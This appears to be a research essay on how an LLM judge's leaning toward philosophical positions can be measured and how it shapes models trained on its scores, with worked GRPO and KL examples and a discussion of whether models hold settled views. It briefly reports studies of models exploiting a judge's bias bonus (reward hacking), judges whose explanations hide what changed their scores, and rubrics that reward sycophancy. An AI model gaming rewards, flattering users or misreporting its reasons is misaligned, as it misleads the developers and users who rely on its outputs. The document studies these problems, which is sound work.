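An easier first attempt could use existing data. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) describes a collection of 30,497 short arguments about 71 debatable propositions, labelled for quality and for the side each argument takes. Researchers could pair arguments of equal quality from opposite sides and have judges score them. However, crowd workers wrote and labelled the arguments, so the labels may reflect the workers' own leanings, and a judge that scores short arguments fairly might not do the same for long essays.

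Asking the judge to explain its scores would not replace the experiment. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false labels to responses, such as a recent or old date, or a human or AI author. The labels changed judges' verdicts, but their explanations never mentioned the labels. A judge might likewise give an essay an extra point for being physicalist and attribute the point to clear writing.

A panel of judge models would not reliably remove a lean either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that majority votes help less than expected because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

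### When one essay is better

A judge can appear to favour a position when the essays defending it are better. Suppose a model writes all the essays, and its training text contains more good arguments for physicalism than for dualism. Its physicalist essays might then deserve scores 0.4 points higher on average. If a fair judge gave them those scores, a researcher who assumed the paired essays were equally good would report a lean towards physicalism.

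The philosophers' ratings are supposed to prevent this, but they work only as well as they measure quality. The usual statistical correction estimates how much the judge's scores rise with the ratings and subtracts that part. If half of the variation in the ratings between pairs is noise, the correction will on average remove only half of the real difference. In this example, the remaining 0.2 points would make a perfectly fair judge appear to lean. It is safer to choose pairs so that neither side is better on average, which leaves little to correct. Choosing pairs by noisy ratings can still leave a difference, so a second set of philosophers should rate the chosen pairs.

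Style can cause the same problem. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026) had two models grade student essays whose content was unchanged but which had grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing added. Every change affected the scores, with effect sizes from 0.64 to 4.25, even when the prompt told the models to ignore style. The smallest effect is larger than the difference between Llama and Gemma on agency and communion. If dualist essays were even slightly more informal, the effect of style could outweigh any lean. Length could also distort the scores, since *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges of debates favoured longer arguments even when those arguments were worse.

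Writers could reduce these differences by having both essays argue that a theory is false because it gives a terrible answer in one case. One essay might reject consequentialism because it implies that we should push a man off a footbridge to save five people. The other might reject deontology because Kant's version implies that we must not lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. The essays could use nearly the same sentences, and the remaining difference would mostly be which answer is more terrible.

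The quality of a philosophical argument depends partly on whether its premises are true, so someone who thinks that pushing the man is right will honestly rate the first essay as weaker. We would not normally call a philosopher biased for marking down an essay whose main premise seems false to them, though we might if they also marked it down for clarity. It would therefore help to have judges score clarity, structure and strength of argument separately, since favouring one position on strength might just reflect a philosophical opinion, but favouring it on clarity would be hard to defend.

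Comparing judges avoids much of this. Suppose one judge scores the realist essays 0.5 points higher than the anti-realist ones, and another judge scores them only 0.1 points higher. If both judges use the scale in the same way, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the essays' real quality. This comparison doesn't require philosophers, but it cannot show which judge is leaning, and it would miss a lean that both share. Christian and colleagues' study of reward models makes a similar comparison. Models built on Llama and Gemma rank "freedom" differently among the greatest things ever, and this difference can be measured even though nobody knows the correct rank.

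Researchers could then ask each judge for its own view and use the same scores to check whether judges that favour a theory also score essays for it higher. Newcomb's problem is a poor choice for this because nearly all models one-box, leaving too few two-boxers for comparison. Normative ethics and eating meat are better, since models have given different answers on both. Researchers could also change one model's answer and see whether its scores change too. Training Kimi K2.6 to defect in prisoner's dilemmas made it more likely to endorse causal decision theory. The versions from before and after that training could both score the same essays on Newcomb's problem. If the later version gave more credit to essays defending two-boxing, at least some of what changed its answers would also have changed its judging.

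## How a judge's leaning changes the model trained on it

How much a judge's leaning changes the trained model depends on how training uses the judge's scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes eight equally good essays for one prompt on normative ethics, four defending consequentialism and four defending deontology. The judge leans toward consequentialism by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, so it gives each consequentialist essay 7.2 and each deontological essay 7.0.

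### Eight essays in one group

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each text with the others that the model wrote for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely, and larger advantages have larger effects.

The mean of the eight scores is 7.1 and every score is 0.1 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.1. The consequentialist essays therefore get an advantage of +1 and the deontological essays get −1. If the judge had given them 8.1 and 6.1 instead, the standard deviation would be 1 and the advantages would be the same. When nothing else separates the essays, a lean of 0.2 points has the same effect as a lean of two points. With only two texts in a group, the size of the difference between their scores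 never affects the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps only its sign, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

Real essays differ in quality. Suppose quality has the same average and a standard deviation of 1 on both sides. The scores then also have a standard deviation of about 1, and the average consequentialist essay's advantage is only about 0.2 higher than the average deontological essay's, instead of 2. If quality follows a bell curve, the deontological essays will score higher on average in about 39 percent of groups because they happen to be better. These chance differences average out over many groups, but the effect of the lean remains. Over 1,000 groups, the average gap would still be about 0.2, give or take 0.02.

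Some developers leave out the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this variant, Dr. GRPO, as a fix for the unstable updates that come from dividing by a very small number. Without the division, the eight equal essays would get +0.1 and −0.1, while a two-point gap would still give +1 and −1, so the size of the lean matters again. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing does harm when scores are noisy and close together, and that skipping it improved the quality and variety of responses in training with a reward model. But leaving out the division doesn't remove a lean. When quality has a standard deviation of 1, the average gap is about 0.2 either way.

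### From even odds to 88 to 12

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities are from the starting model's. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution that does this best:

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β)

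Here *y* is an essay, π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of writing it, π\*(*y*) is the probability at the optimum, and *R*(*y*) is the judge's score. A larger β means a stronger penalty. The symbol ∝ means the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1, and exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

The rescaling cancels when we divide the formula for one essay by the formula for another. If the two are equally good and defend different theories, their scores differ only by the lean, so

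new odds = old odds × exp(lean/β)

A lean of 0.2 and a β of 0.1 multiply the odds of the favoured view by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that began by defending each theory half the time would end up defending consequentialism 88 percent of the time and deontology 12 percent. The table gives the favoured view's share for other values, starting from even odds.

| Lean | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
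| 0.1 points | 73% | 55% | 52% |
| 0.2 points | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 0.5 points | 99% | 73% | 62% |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) draws attention to this exponential growth and notes that equal rewards leave the starting ratio between two texts unchanged. A perfectly fair judge would therefore not correct a leaning the model already had. A model that began at 60 to 40 would stay there with the fair judge, but would move to 92 to 8 with our leaning judge.

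The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the lean stays the same throughout, and that the starting model's essays for the two theories are equally good on average and vary equally in quality. It also assumes that training uses the raw score. If the developer converts the ten-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1, the lean becomes 0.02, and the same β of 0.1 gives only 55 to 45. Standard GRPO divides scores by the group's standard deviation, which rescales them by a different amount for each group, so the formula does not describe it exactly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which uses the same kind of optimum to study biased human raters, cautions that the change in practice depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how rewards vary. The 88 percent is therefore best read as the share that training moves toward, which the trained model may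 not reach.

### Ways a lean gets into the score

In *Judging the Judges*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, so it also decides how much each criterion counts. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models such ratings as a weighted sum with errors in the weights. The paper examines weights that drift, but consistently wrong weights can produce a lean. Suppose consequentialist essays deserve 8 for clarity and 6 for subtlety, and deontological essays deserve the reverse. With equal weights, both get 7. A judge that gives clarity 55 percent of the weight scores them 7.1 and 6.9, a lean of 0.2 toward consequentialist essays, even though it has marked both qualities correctly.

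If the judge checks each criterion separately and a program adds up the points, the judge no longer sets the weights, but it can still misjudge whether an essay meets a criterion. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that a weak judge had 10.3 percent false positives and 6.8 percent false negatives on medical rubrics, and 19.8 and 4.4 percent on scientific ones. Such errors create a lean if they favour one side. Suppose "answers the strongest objection" is worth one point out of ten and none of the essays meets this criterion. If the judge wrongly gives the point to 30 percent of the consequentialist essays and 10 percent of the deontological ones, the consequentialist essays again gain an average advantage of 0.2 points. Training can also make such errors more common. Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that had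 been credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 percent.

Even a judge that applies its rubric without mistakes will reproduce any leaning in the rubric. A model asked to write a rubric might include "considers the effects on everyone involved" but omit rights and promises. Sometimes researchers write the leaning in themselves. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and a judge scored their reasoning partly for "deontological consistency". Nobody had checked this judge against human moral judgments.

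A rubric's weights can be a problem even when every criterion is sensible. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into a rubric of 329 criteria. They then had the models they were about to train rank responses, and fitted the weights of 89 criteria to those rankings. With Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) came out positive, although the constitution discourages it. They noticed this only because sycophancy was a separate criterion. A fitted preference for consequentialism would go unnoticed unless the rubric had a criterion for that too.

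### Do opinions actually change?

Gaebler and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that changing a rubric can change a model's opinions. They raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, or did the opposite. For each prompt, they picked the response with the highest total score and trained the model to imitate it. They tested the models on 2,000 questions about 25 US political topics. All three models moved in the rewarded direction, including on topics left out of training. Two of them, Gemma and Qwen, could be moved at least as far in either direction as any existing model in the comparison.

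Picking the response the judge scores highest can exaggerate a small lean, much as dividing by the standard deviation does. With the eight equally good essays, the pick would be consequentialist every time, however small the lean. If their quality varied with a standard deviation of 1, the pick would be consequentialist about 58 percent of the time.

*MoralReason* (2025) used GRPO to reward models for using a chosen moral framework. Over 150 training steps, models rewarded for utilitarian or deontological reasoning shifted towards that framework, and the shift carried over to cases unlike those in training. Virtue ethics was harder to instil.

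The researchers in both experiments introduced the leaning on purpose and made it strong enough to notice. An accidental leaning would be weaker, and the model might never learn it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied when models do learn a judge's biases. They treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. To control the bias, they added a bonus to the score whenever a response contained a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It did so sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good responses early in training. In the other two runs, the model probably produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

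Half of the eight essays already have a consequentialist conclusion, so such conclusions are common enough that training should easily find a judge's lean toward them. But the usual bonus in Wang and colleagues' experiments was 0.5, and the smallest was 0.3, on a scale where a score above 0.5 counted as completing the task. Our lean is equivalent to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would pick up a lean that small.

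*Value Drifts* (2025), however, found that preference training on two popular data sets changed models' stances little or not at all, with all three training methods it tried. The stances came mostly from the earlier stage, in which models learn to imitate example responses. Preference training may have had little effect because ordinary preference data seldom contrast two opinions on the same question. Models' opinions do change when the data contrast opposing views. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) trained copies of the same model on feedback that leaned heavily Democratic or heavily Republican, and the copies diverged on 160 survey questions that the training had not included. This happened in all three model families, though the study deliberately made the contrast strong. Essays on normative ethics, with consequentialist and deontological answers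 in the same group, are more like these contrasting data than like ordinary preference data.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers, varying the share that gave one group's majority opinion from 0 to 100 percent. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the more common group's opinions more strongly than the data did. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO gives a model less to learn from once most of its answers agree. The same would happen with the essays. Once all eight defend consequentialism, they all score 7.2 and have an advantage of zero, so the judge's leaning no longer changes the model.

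A model's leaning may be hard to undo by the time a developer discovers it. Models kept most of their initial preference after direct preference optimisation on balanced data. In some strongly one-sided models, training that included GRPO could not restore balance, whatever mixture of opinions was used. The developer would therefore need to do more than replace the judge.

### A panel of three judges

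Averaging several judges' scores reduces random noise but not a lean the judges share. Suppose a single judge's scores for the eight equal essays contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, in addition to the lean of 0.2. Averaging three judges with independent noise reduces the noise to 0.6/√3, or about 0.35, but if all three share the lean, it stays at 0.2.

With standard GRPO, the panel would make the problem worse. It reduces the noise that had partly masked the lean, so the standard deviation of the scores falls from about 0.61 to 0.36 and the average gap in advantage between the two sides rises from 0.33 to 0.55.

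A panel helps if only one judge leans. If three judges' leans are 0, 0 and 0.6, the mean is 0.2 but the median is 0. *RoPoLL* (2026) argues that biased judges are a bigger threat to panels than imprecise ones, and so recommends a robust average, the geometric median, which for single scores is the ordinary median. A median can't help when most of the panel leans the same way.

Judges' errors also tend to coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and choosing different model families, prompts or training seeds did not get rid of the shared errors. The number of independent judges that *n* judges are worth is approximately

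*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. At 0.39, our three judges would be worth 1.7, and the noise would fall only to 0.46.

*Judging the Judges* tests an alternative to averaging judges' scores, in which training ignores any response that two judges strongly disagree about. On a medical benchmark, the model trained this way scored 0.347, compared with 0.307 for plain averaging and 0.339 for the best single judge. But judges that share a leaning agree about the essays it affects, so this method would not correct that leaning.

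### Subtracting the lean

If matched essays show that the judge favours consequentialism by 0.2 points, the developer can subtract 0.2 from the score of every consequentialist essay. All eight essays then score 7.0, so none is rewarded over the others.

Developers already do something similar for length, because judges tend to overrate long responses. In *Judging the Judges*, a length penalty cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the benchmark score rose slightly. Length is easier to correct for because a program can count characters, while a person or model has to decide which theory an essay defends. The size of the leaning also has to be estimated. With 196 matched pairs whose score differences have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.07.

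If the developer measures the lean as 0.15 instead of 0.2 and subtracts that, the consequentialist essays score 7.05 and the others 7.0. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, here 0.025, so the essays still get +1 and −1, exactly as they would if uncorrected. Without the division, the correction helps much more. With a β of 0.1, the remaining lean of 0.05 moves a model from even odds to 62 to 38 at the optimum, whereas the full lean would move it to 88 to 12. Subtracting a lean therefore works better without the division, at least when many essays are close in quality.

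The sycophancy experiment roughly matched this expectation. When Gaebler and colleagues penalised sycophancy, their models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it. Some of this dependence remained even with large penalties, partly because the judge's sycophancy scores were imprecise.

The lean may also change as the model learns to write differently, so the developer would have to measure it again during training, preferably with a second judge as a check. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) shows why. It rewarded models for solving maths problems in varied ways, as judged by a Qwen model. A GPT model that was not used in training, and that the researchers had calibrated against people, rated the solutions as less varied than without this reward. The Qwen judge rated the same models' solutions as more varied than the GPT judge did.

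### Comparing essays that reach the same conclusion

The developer could instead compare each essay only with others on the same side. The four consequentialist essays each score 7.2, so each gets an advantage of zero. The four deontological essays each score 7.0, so they also get zero. This cancels a constant lean of any size without anyone having to measure it. When quality varies, training still rewards the better essays on each side.

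When essays are compared only with others that reach the same conclusion, training no longer rewards a model for reaching a better supported one. Suppose the prompt asks whether John Stuart Mill was a utilitarian, and essays that say yes deserve an 8 while those that say no deserve a 4. The essays that say no are all average for their group, so training doesn't discourage the model from writing them. A developer might accept this for normative ethics, where philosophers are split, but would need to decide in advance which questions are open enough to treat this way, and that decision can introduce its own leaning.

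In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a small Gemma model wrote eight essays on a moral dilemma, all from the same assigned framework, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics, and then judged them against each other. Training changed the style a good deal, with words like "must" and "should" becoming more common by about one standard deviation. But no framework became dominant, and Kantian vocabulary in the Kantian essays fell from 21.9 to 18.9 per 1,000 words.

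The paper concludes that the training does not commit the model to a single philosophical school. The design makes this result likely even if the judge favours one school, because the judge never compared a utilitarian essay with a Kantian one. The training could still have passed on a leaning towards particular verdicts. The prompts fixed the framework but not the verdict, so if two Kantian essays disagreed about whether to break a promise, the judge could have favoured one for its verdict.

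## What the measurements cannot show

If a model picks physicalism in five runs out of five, this does not establish that it has a settled view about the mind, that it believes physicalism, or that its next version will give the same answer. Nor does its agreement with most philosophers establish that it understands the subject. Other evidence on each of these points is mixed.

### Repeated answers and settled views

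Lopez-Sola and colleagues provide the best evidence for settled views, since the eight models they tested seldom gave contradictory answers over ten runs. To check whether the models were merely repeating learned answers to familiar sentences, they also reworded all 18 items on how good, safe, enticing and alive the world is. Scores on the four scales hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the original and reworded scores and an average difference of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

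Each score is an average over at least five items, though, so changes in individual answers can cancel out. This check did not cover the 42 questions on morality, knowledge and reality, which are more like those in the PhilPapers Survey.

Individual answers can be much less stable. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and no neutral option. They first showed ten models the options without telling them to pick one. The most compliant model picked one for 76 percent of the statements, while four models never did and a fifth did so once. In a sample of 100 responses where the model picked no option, 63 contained arguments for both sides and six were refusals.

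When the prompt required a model to choose an answer, small changes in wording could reverse that answer. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 14.

Röttger and colleagues then had these two models write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when choosing from the list and mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. The free-text answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian, but a tendency to disagree in free text could produce this result without any change in politics. Rewriting each statement to claim the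 opposite would help test this, because the same tendency would then push the answers to the left.

Those models are old, and newer ones refuse less. But *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) also found that the values five small open models favoured in short answers correlated only weakly with those they favoured in long ones. Two kinds of long answer matched each other just as poorly, so it would be a mistake to treat long answers as a model's real view and short ones as a distortion.

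Long answers also need a grader. *D2VBench* (2026) notes that annotators often disagree about whether a piece of reasoning about values is reasonable, so it converts open questions back into multiple choice.

### Changes under counterargument

A settled view should survive at least some counterarguments. An informal 2026 test gave three open models ten dilemmas from writers such as Confucius, Cicero and Machiavelli. Each model answered each dilemma three times, then three more times after reading a strong argument for the other side.

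| Model | Answers changed (of 30) | Dilemmas with any change (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6 | 3 |

Qwen changed the most answers, but only one more than the next model. Half of its changes came from a single question, whether we should judge a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian more harshly than an equally reckless driver who doesn't. Qwen switched from yes to no in all three runs, while Mistral kept answering yes.

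Mistral's answers may reflect a considered view, or they may be largely unaffected by anything a user adds. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because it used only strong arguments. Adding weak arguments would help, since a model that weighs arguments should change its answer more often for strong ones than for weak ones.

A model can also give the same answer as before but with a lower probability. Wang and Koch (2026) could detect this in *Beyond Sycophancy* because they measured how likely a model was to choose each point on a seven-point scale. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with an argument for a particular position. When that position was one or two points from the model's own, its average answer moved 30 to 50 percent of the way there, depending on the model. When the position was at least four points away, the answer moved only 7 to 24 percent of the way.

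People are also more open to views close to their own, so this movement doesn't show that the models have no views. The pattern did not hold on 17 factual questions, where Qwen-3.7-Max's answers did not shift at all. At least for that model, moral answers were easier to shift than factual ones.

Wang and Koch also made up positions and attributed them to the model, the user or another AI. Models were generally more influenced by positions described as their own earlier answers. A model that defends its answer later in the same conversation may therefore just be sticking to whatever was presented as its earlier answer.

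Long conversations can change answers too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9 percent. These figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose topics on which models from different companies often disagree.

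### Role-play and belief

Even a perfectly stable answer might not express a belief. Röttger and colleagues describe an account by Murray Shanahan and others in which a chatbot is a role-player that can take on many characters. An actor who plays a priest affirms God's existence every night, whatever he believes. A model that answers "moral realism" might likewise be playing an assistant who would say that.

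Some results fit this account. For example, when Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models the role of a tax accountant, the models became more likely to favour hierarchical authority and a human-centred view of nature. This shift looks more like a prediction of what tax accountants would say than a change in the models' own leanings.

However, Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models trained only to predict text. Röttger and colleagues reply that companies train assistants further, which gives them default positions, and that it makes sense to ask what these are. The default character can also be hard to remove. In all 173 recorded attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. A defender of the role-play account could respond that Claude was still playing a role when it refused, that of an honest assistant.

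Lopez-Sola and colleagues avoid this dispute by using "belief" in a weaker sense. For them, a model believes something if treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. David Chalmers calls such states "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs.

This standard is undemanding, but a questionnaire alone can't show that a model meets it. If a model calls eating meat impermissible but recommends steakhouses to anyone who asks for a restaurant, its answer is a poor guide to its behaviour. Geng and colleagues measured both stated positions and actions, such as which tool a model chose for a task. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's actions had changed in 40 percent of cases and GPT-5's in 41 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its stated positions, while GPT-5's changed less often. These totals don't show whether a model's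 words and actions changed on the same questions, which matters more than whether the percentages are close.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports on ten models that each answered 40 questionnaire items and gave 1,440 responses to situations in which values conflict. GPT-4o scored how far each response acted on a value and, separately, how far it endorsed that value. The second score is meant to identify models that merely simulate a value, but a convincing simulation would also sound like an endorsement. The same data could support a more informative test of whether a model's 40 answers predict its 1,440 responses. If they did, the model would have something like quasi-beliefs about those values.

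For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model has beliefs. In Northeastern University's article, Freeborn is wary of the word "beliefs" but argues that we can still learn something from surveys about the stances users will meet in conversation. A student whose chatbot always defends physicalism will hear the same arguments whether or not the chatbot believes them.

The role-play account still matters in practice because a leaning that belongs to a role may disappear when the role changes. A model acting as a tutor or a judge has a different role from one answering a survey, so a developer should test the model with the instructions it will have in deployment. Röttger and colleagues similarly recommend making claims about particular uses instead of about a model in general.

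### Agreement with philosophers

The PhilPapers results have been online for years, and many papers and blog posts repeat them, so a model that agrees with philosophers may be recalling the survey. Claude Fable 5 may have done this when it two-boxed by default on Newcomb's problem. But recall can't explain every result, because the models in the 2026 poll chose deflationary realism roughly three times as often as philosophers do.

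Writing new questions only partly solves the problem of memorised answers. Geng and colleagues had models generate questions from 39 moral principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. A model could not have memorised answers to those questions, but its training data probably included plenty of writing about the principles.

Agreement with philosophers is also a poor measure of skill. In the January 2025 poll, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 each gave the philosophers' most popular answer to four of the five questions, which covered moral realism, the mind, the experience machine, normative ethics and eating animals. If philosophers' answers to the five questions were independent, about a quarter of philosophers would give the most popular answer to at least four, and only 4 percent would do so on all five. A model that gave the most popular answer to all 100 questions in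 the survey would resemble a summary of the results more than it resembled any individual philosopher.

A model can also match people on average while combining views in ways that people don't. Libovický (2026) showed this with the World Values Survey in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. The measured similarity depended on whether the model reasoned before answering and whether it sampled its answers or always gave the most likely one, so a researcher could overestimate or underestimate the similarity.

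To find out how much a model relies on recall, researchers could ask it for its own answer to each survey question and, in a separate conversation, what percentage of philosophers chose each option. They should ask many times; Libovický recommends dozens of samples. The table shows how to interpret the results for Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is more popular among philosophers.

| Model's own answer | Answer it thinks is more popular | Possible explanations |
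|---|---|---|
| two boxes | two boxes | recall, deference or independent reasoning |
| one box | two boxes | it knows the more popular answer and departs from it |
| one box | one box | it defers to a majority it has misjudged, or assumes that philosophers share its view |
| two boxes | one box | something other than deference to the majority |

When the two answers match, researchers need more evidence to explain why. They could write new questions, put them to philosophers, and test the models before publishing the results. A model that relies on recall should agree with philosophers less on the new questions than on equally difficult old ones. Researchers could also tell the model about an invented survey result, chosen at random, and see whether its own answer changes to match.

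A model might have reached the popular answers by bad arguments, even if it did so without recalling them or deferring to others. Testing its competence requires questions with correct answers, such as the 407 in DTBench, or philosophers who can assess its reasoning.

### Philosophers' majorities

When a model disagrees with most philosophers, the survey doesn't show which side, if either, is right. Contested questions have no agreed answers to check against, and majority opinion changes. In the departments used to compare the 2009 and 2020 surveys, support for classical logic, the standard system that students learn first, fell from 52 percent to 40 percent. A model that favoured classical logic would have agreed with a majority in 2009 but not in 2020.

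Majorities also depend on who responds. The 2020 survey favoured philosophers who publish in English and overrepresented specialists in metaphysics and the theory of knowledge, whose share of respondents was about one and a half times their share of those invited. Specialists in traditions such as Asian or continental philosophy responded at about half the expected rate. Correcting for field and gender reduced the share who consider true contradictions impossible from 54 to 45 percent, though most results changed much less.

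Specialists may be a better authority than philosophers in general. Someone who has worked on Newcomb's problem for twenty years will know objections that others have never considered. We defer to specialists in most subjects for this reason. A developer with no opinion on the problem could reasonably give some weight to the fact that 73 percent of decision theorists take two boxes.

In many other subjects, we can check specialists' claims against results, such as whether an engineer's bridge stands, but we have no comparable test for a theory of rational choice. Specialists also choose their fields. Leaving out "other" answers, 69 percent of metaphysicians favour heavyweight realism about what exists, compared with 40 percent of other philosophers. Only 23 percent of metaphysicians favour the deflationary realism that models prefer. Studying metaphysics may have convinced them that its questions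 are deep, but people who found those questions shallow would probably have chosen another field. Surveying students before they specialise and again ten years later would help to separate these explanations.

Specialists also learn from one another, so they may make the same mistakes. The formula for judges with correlated errors applies to them too. If the average correlation between the errors of the 48 decision theorists were 0.2, their views would provide less evidence than those of five independent theorists. Nobody knows the real correlation, but a large majority among people with similar training is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

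Some errors are easier to identify because they don't depend on which philosophical view is right. For example, text-davinci-003 apparently confused philosophical zombies with fictional ones. A model also makes a mistake if it calls the same act both permissible and wrong.

### Earlier and later versions

Results for one model may not apply to its successor. Wang and Koch found that arguments became much less effective beyond a certain distance from the model's own position, about 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 4.5 for GPT-5.4. Röttger and colleagues found differences even between two versions of Mistral 7B. The first picked an option every time it was told to, however forceful the wording, while the second complied most often when the wording was mildest.

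Differences between polls, such as the one over eating meat, are harder to interpret because the wording may differ too. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* allows a fairer comparison because it gives the same questions to successive models from the same company, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model may even be withdrawn before a study is finished. Lopez-Sola and colleagues collected their data between November 2025 and October 2026. Qwen3 235B went out of service on 9 October, so they have no result for it on one of their safety tests. Other researchers can still run it on their own machines because it is an open model, but once a closed model is withdrawn, nobody outside the company that made it can run it.

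Closed models can also change without getting a new name. GPT-4o's answers to the switch case, for example, changed within nine days. Anyone who reports a model's leaning should therefore give the dates of the runs as well as the version.
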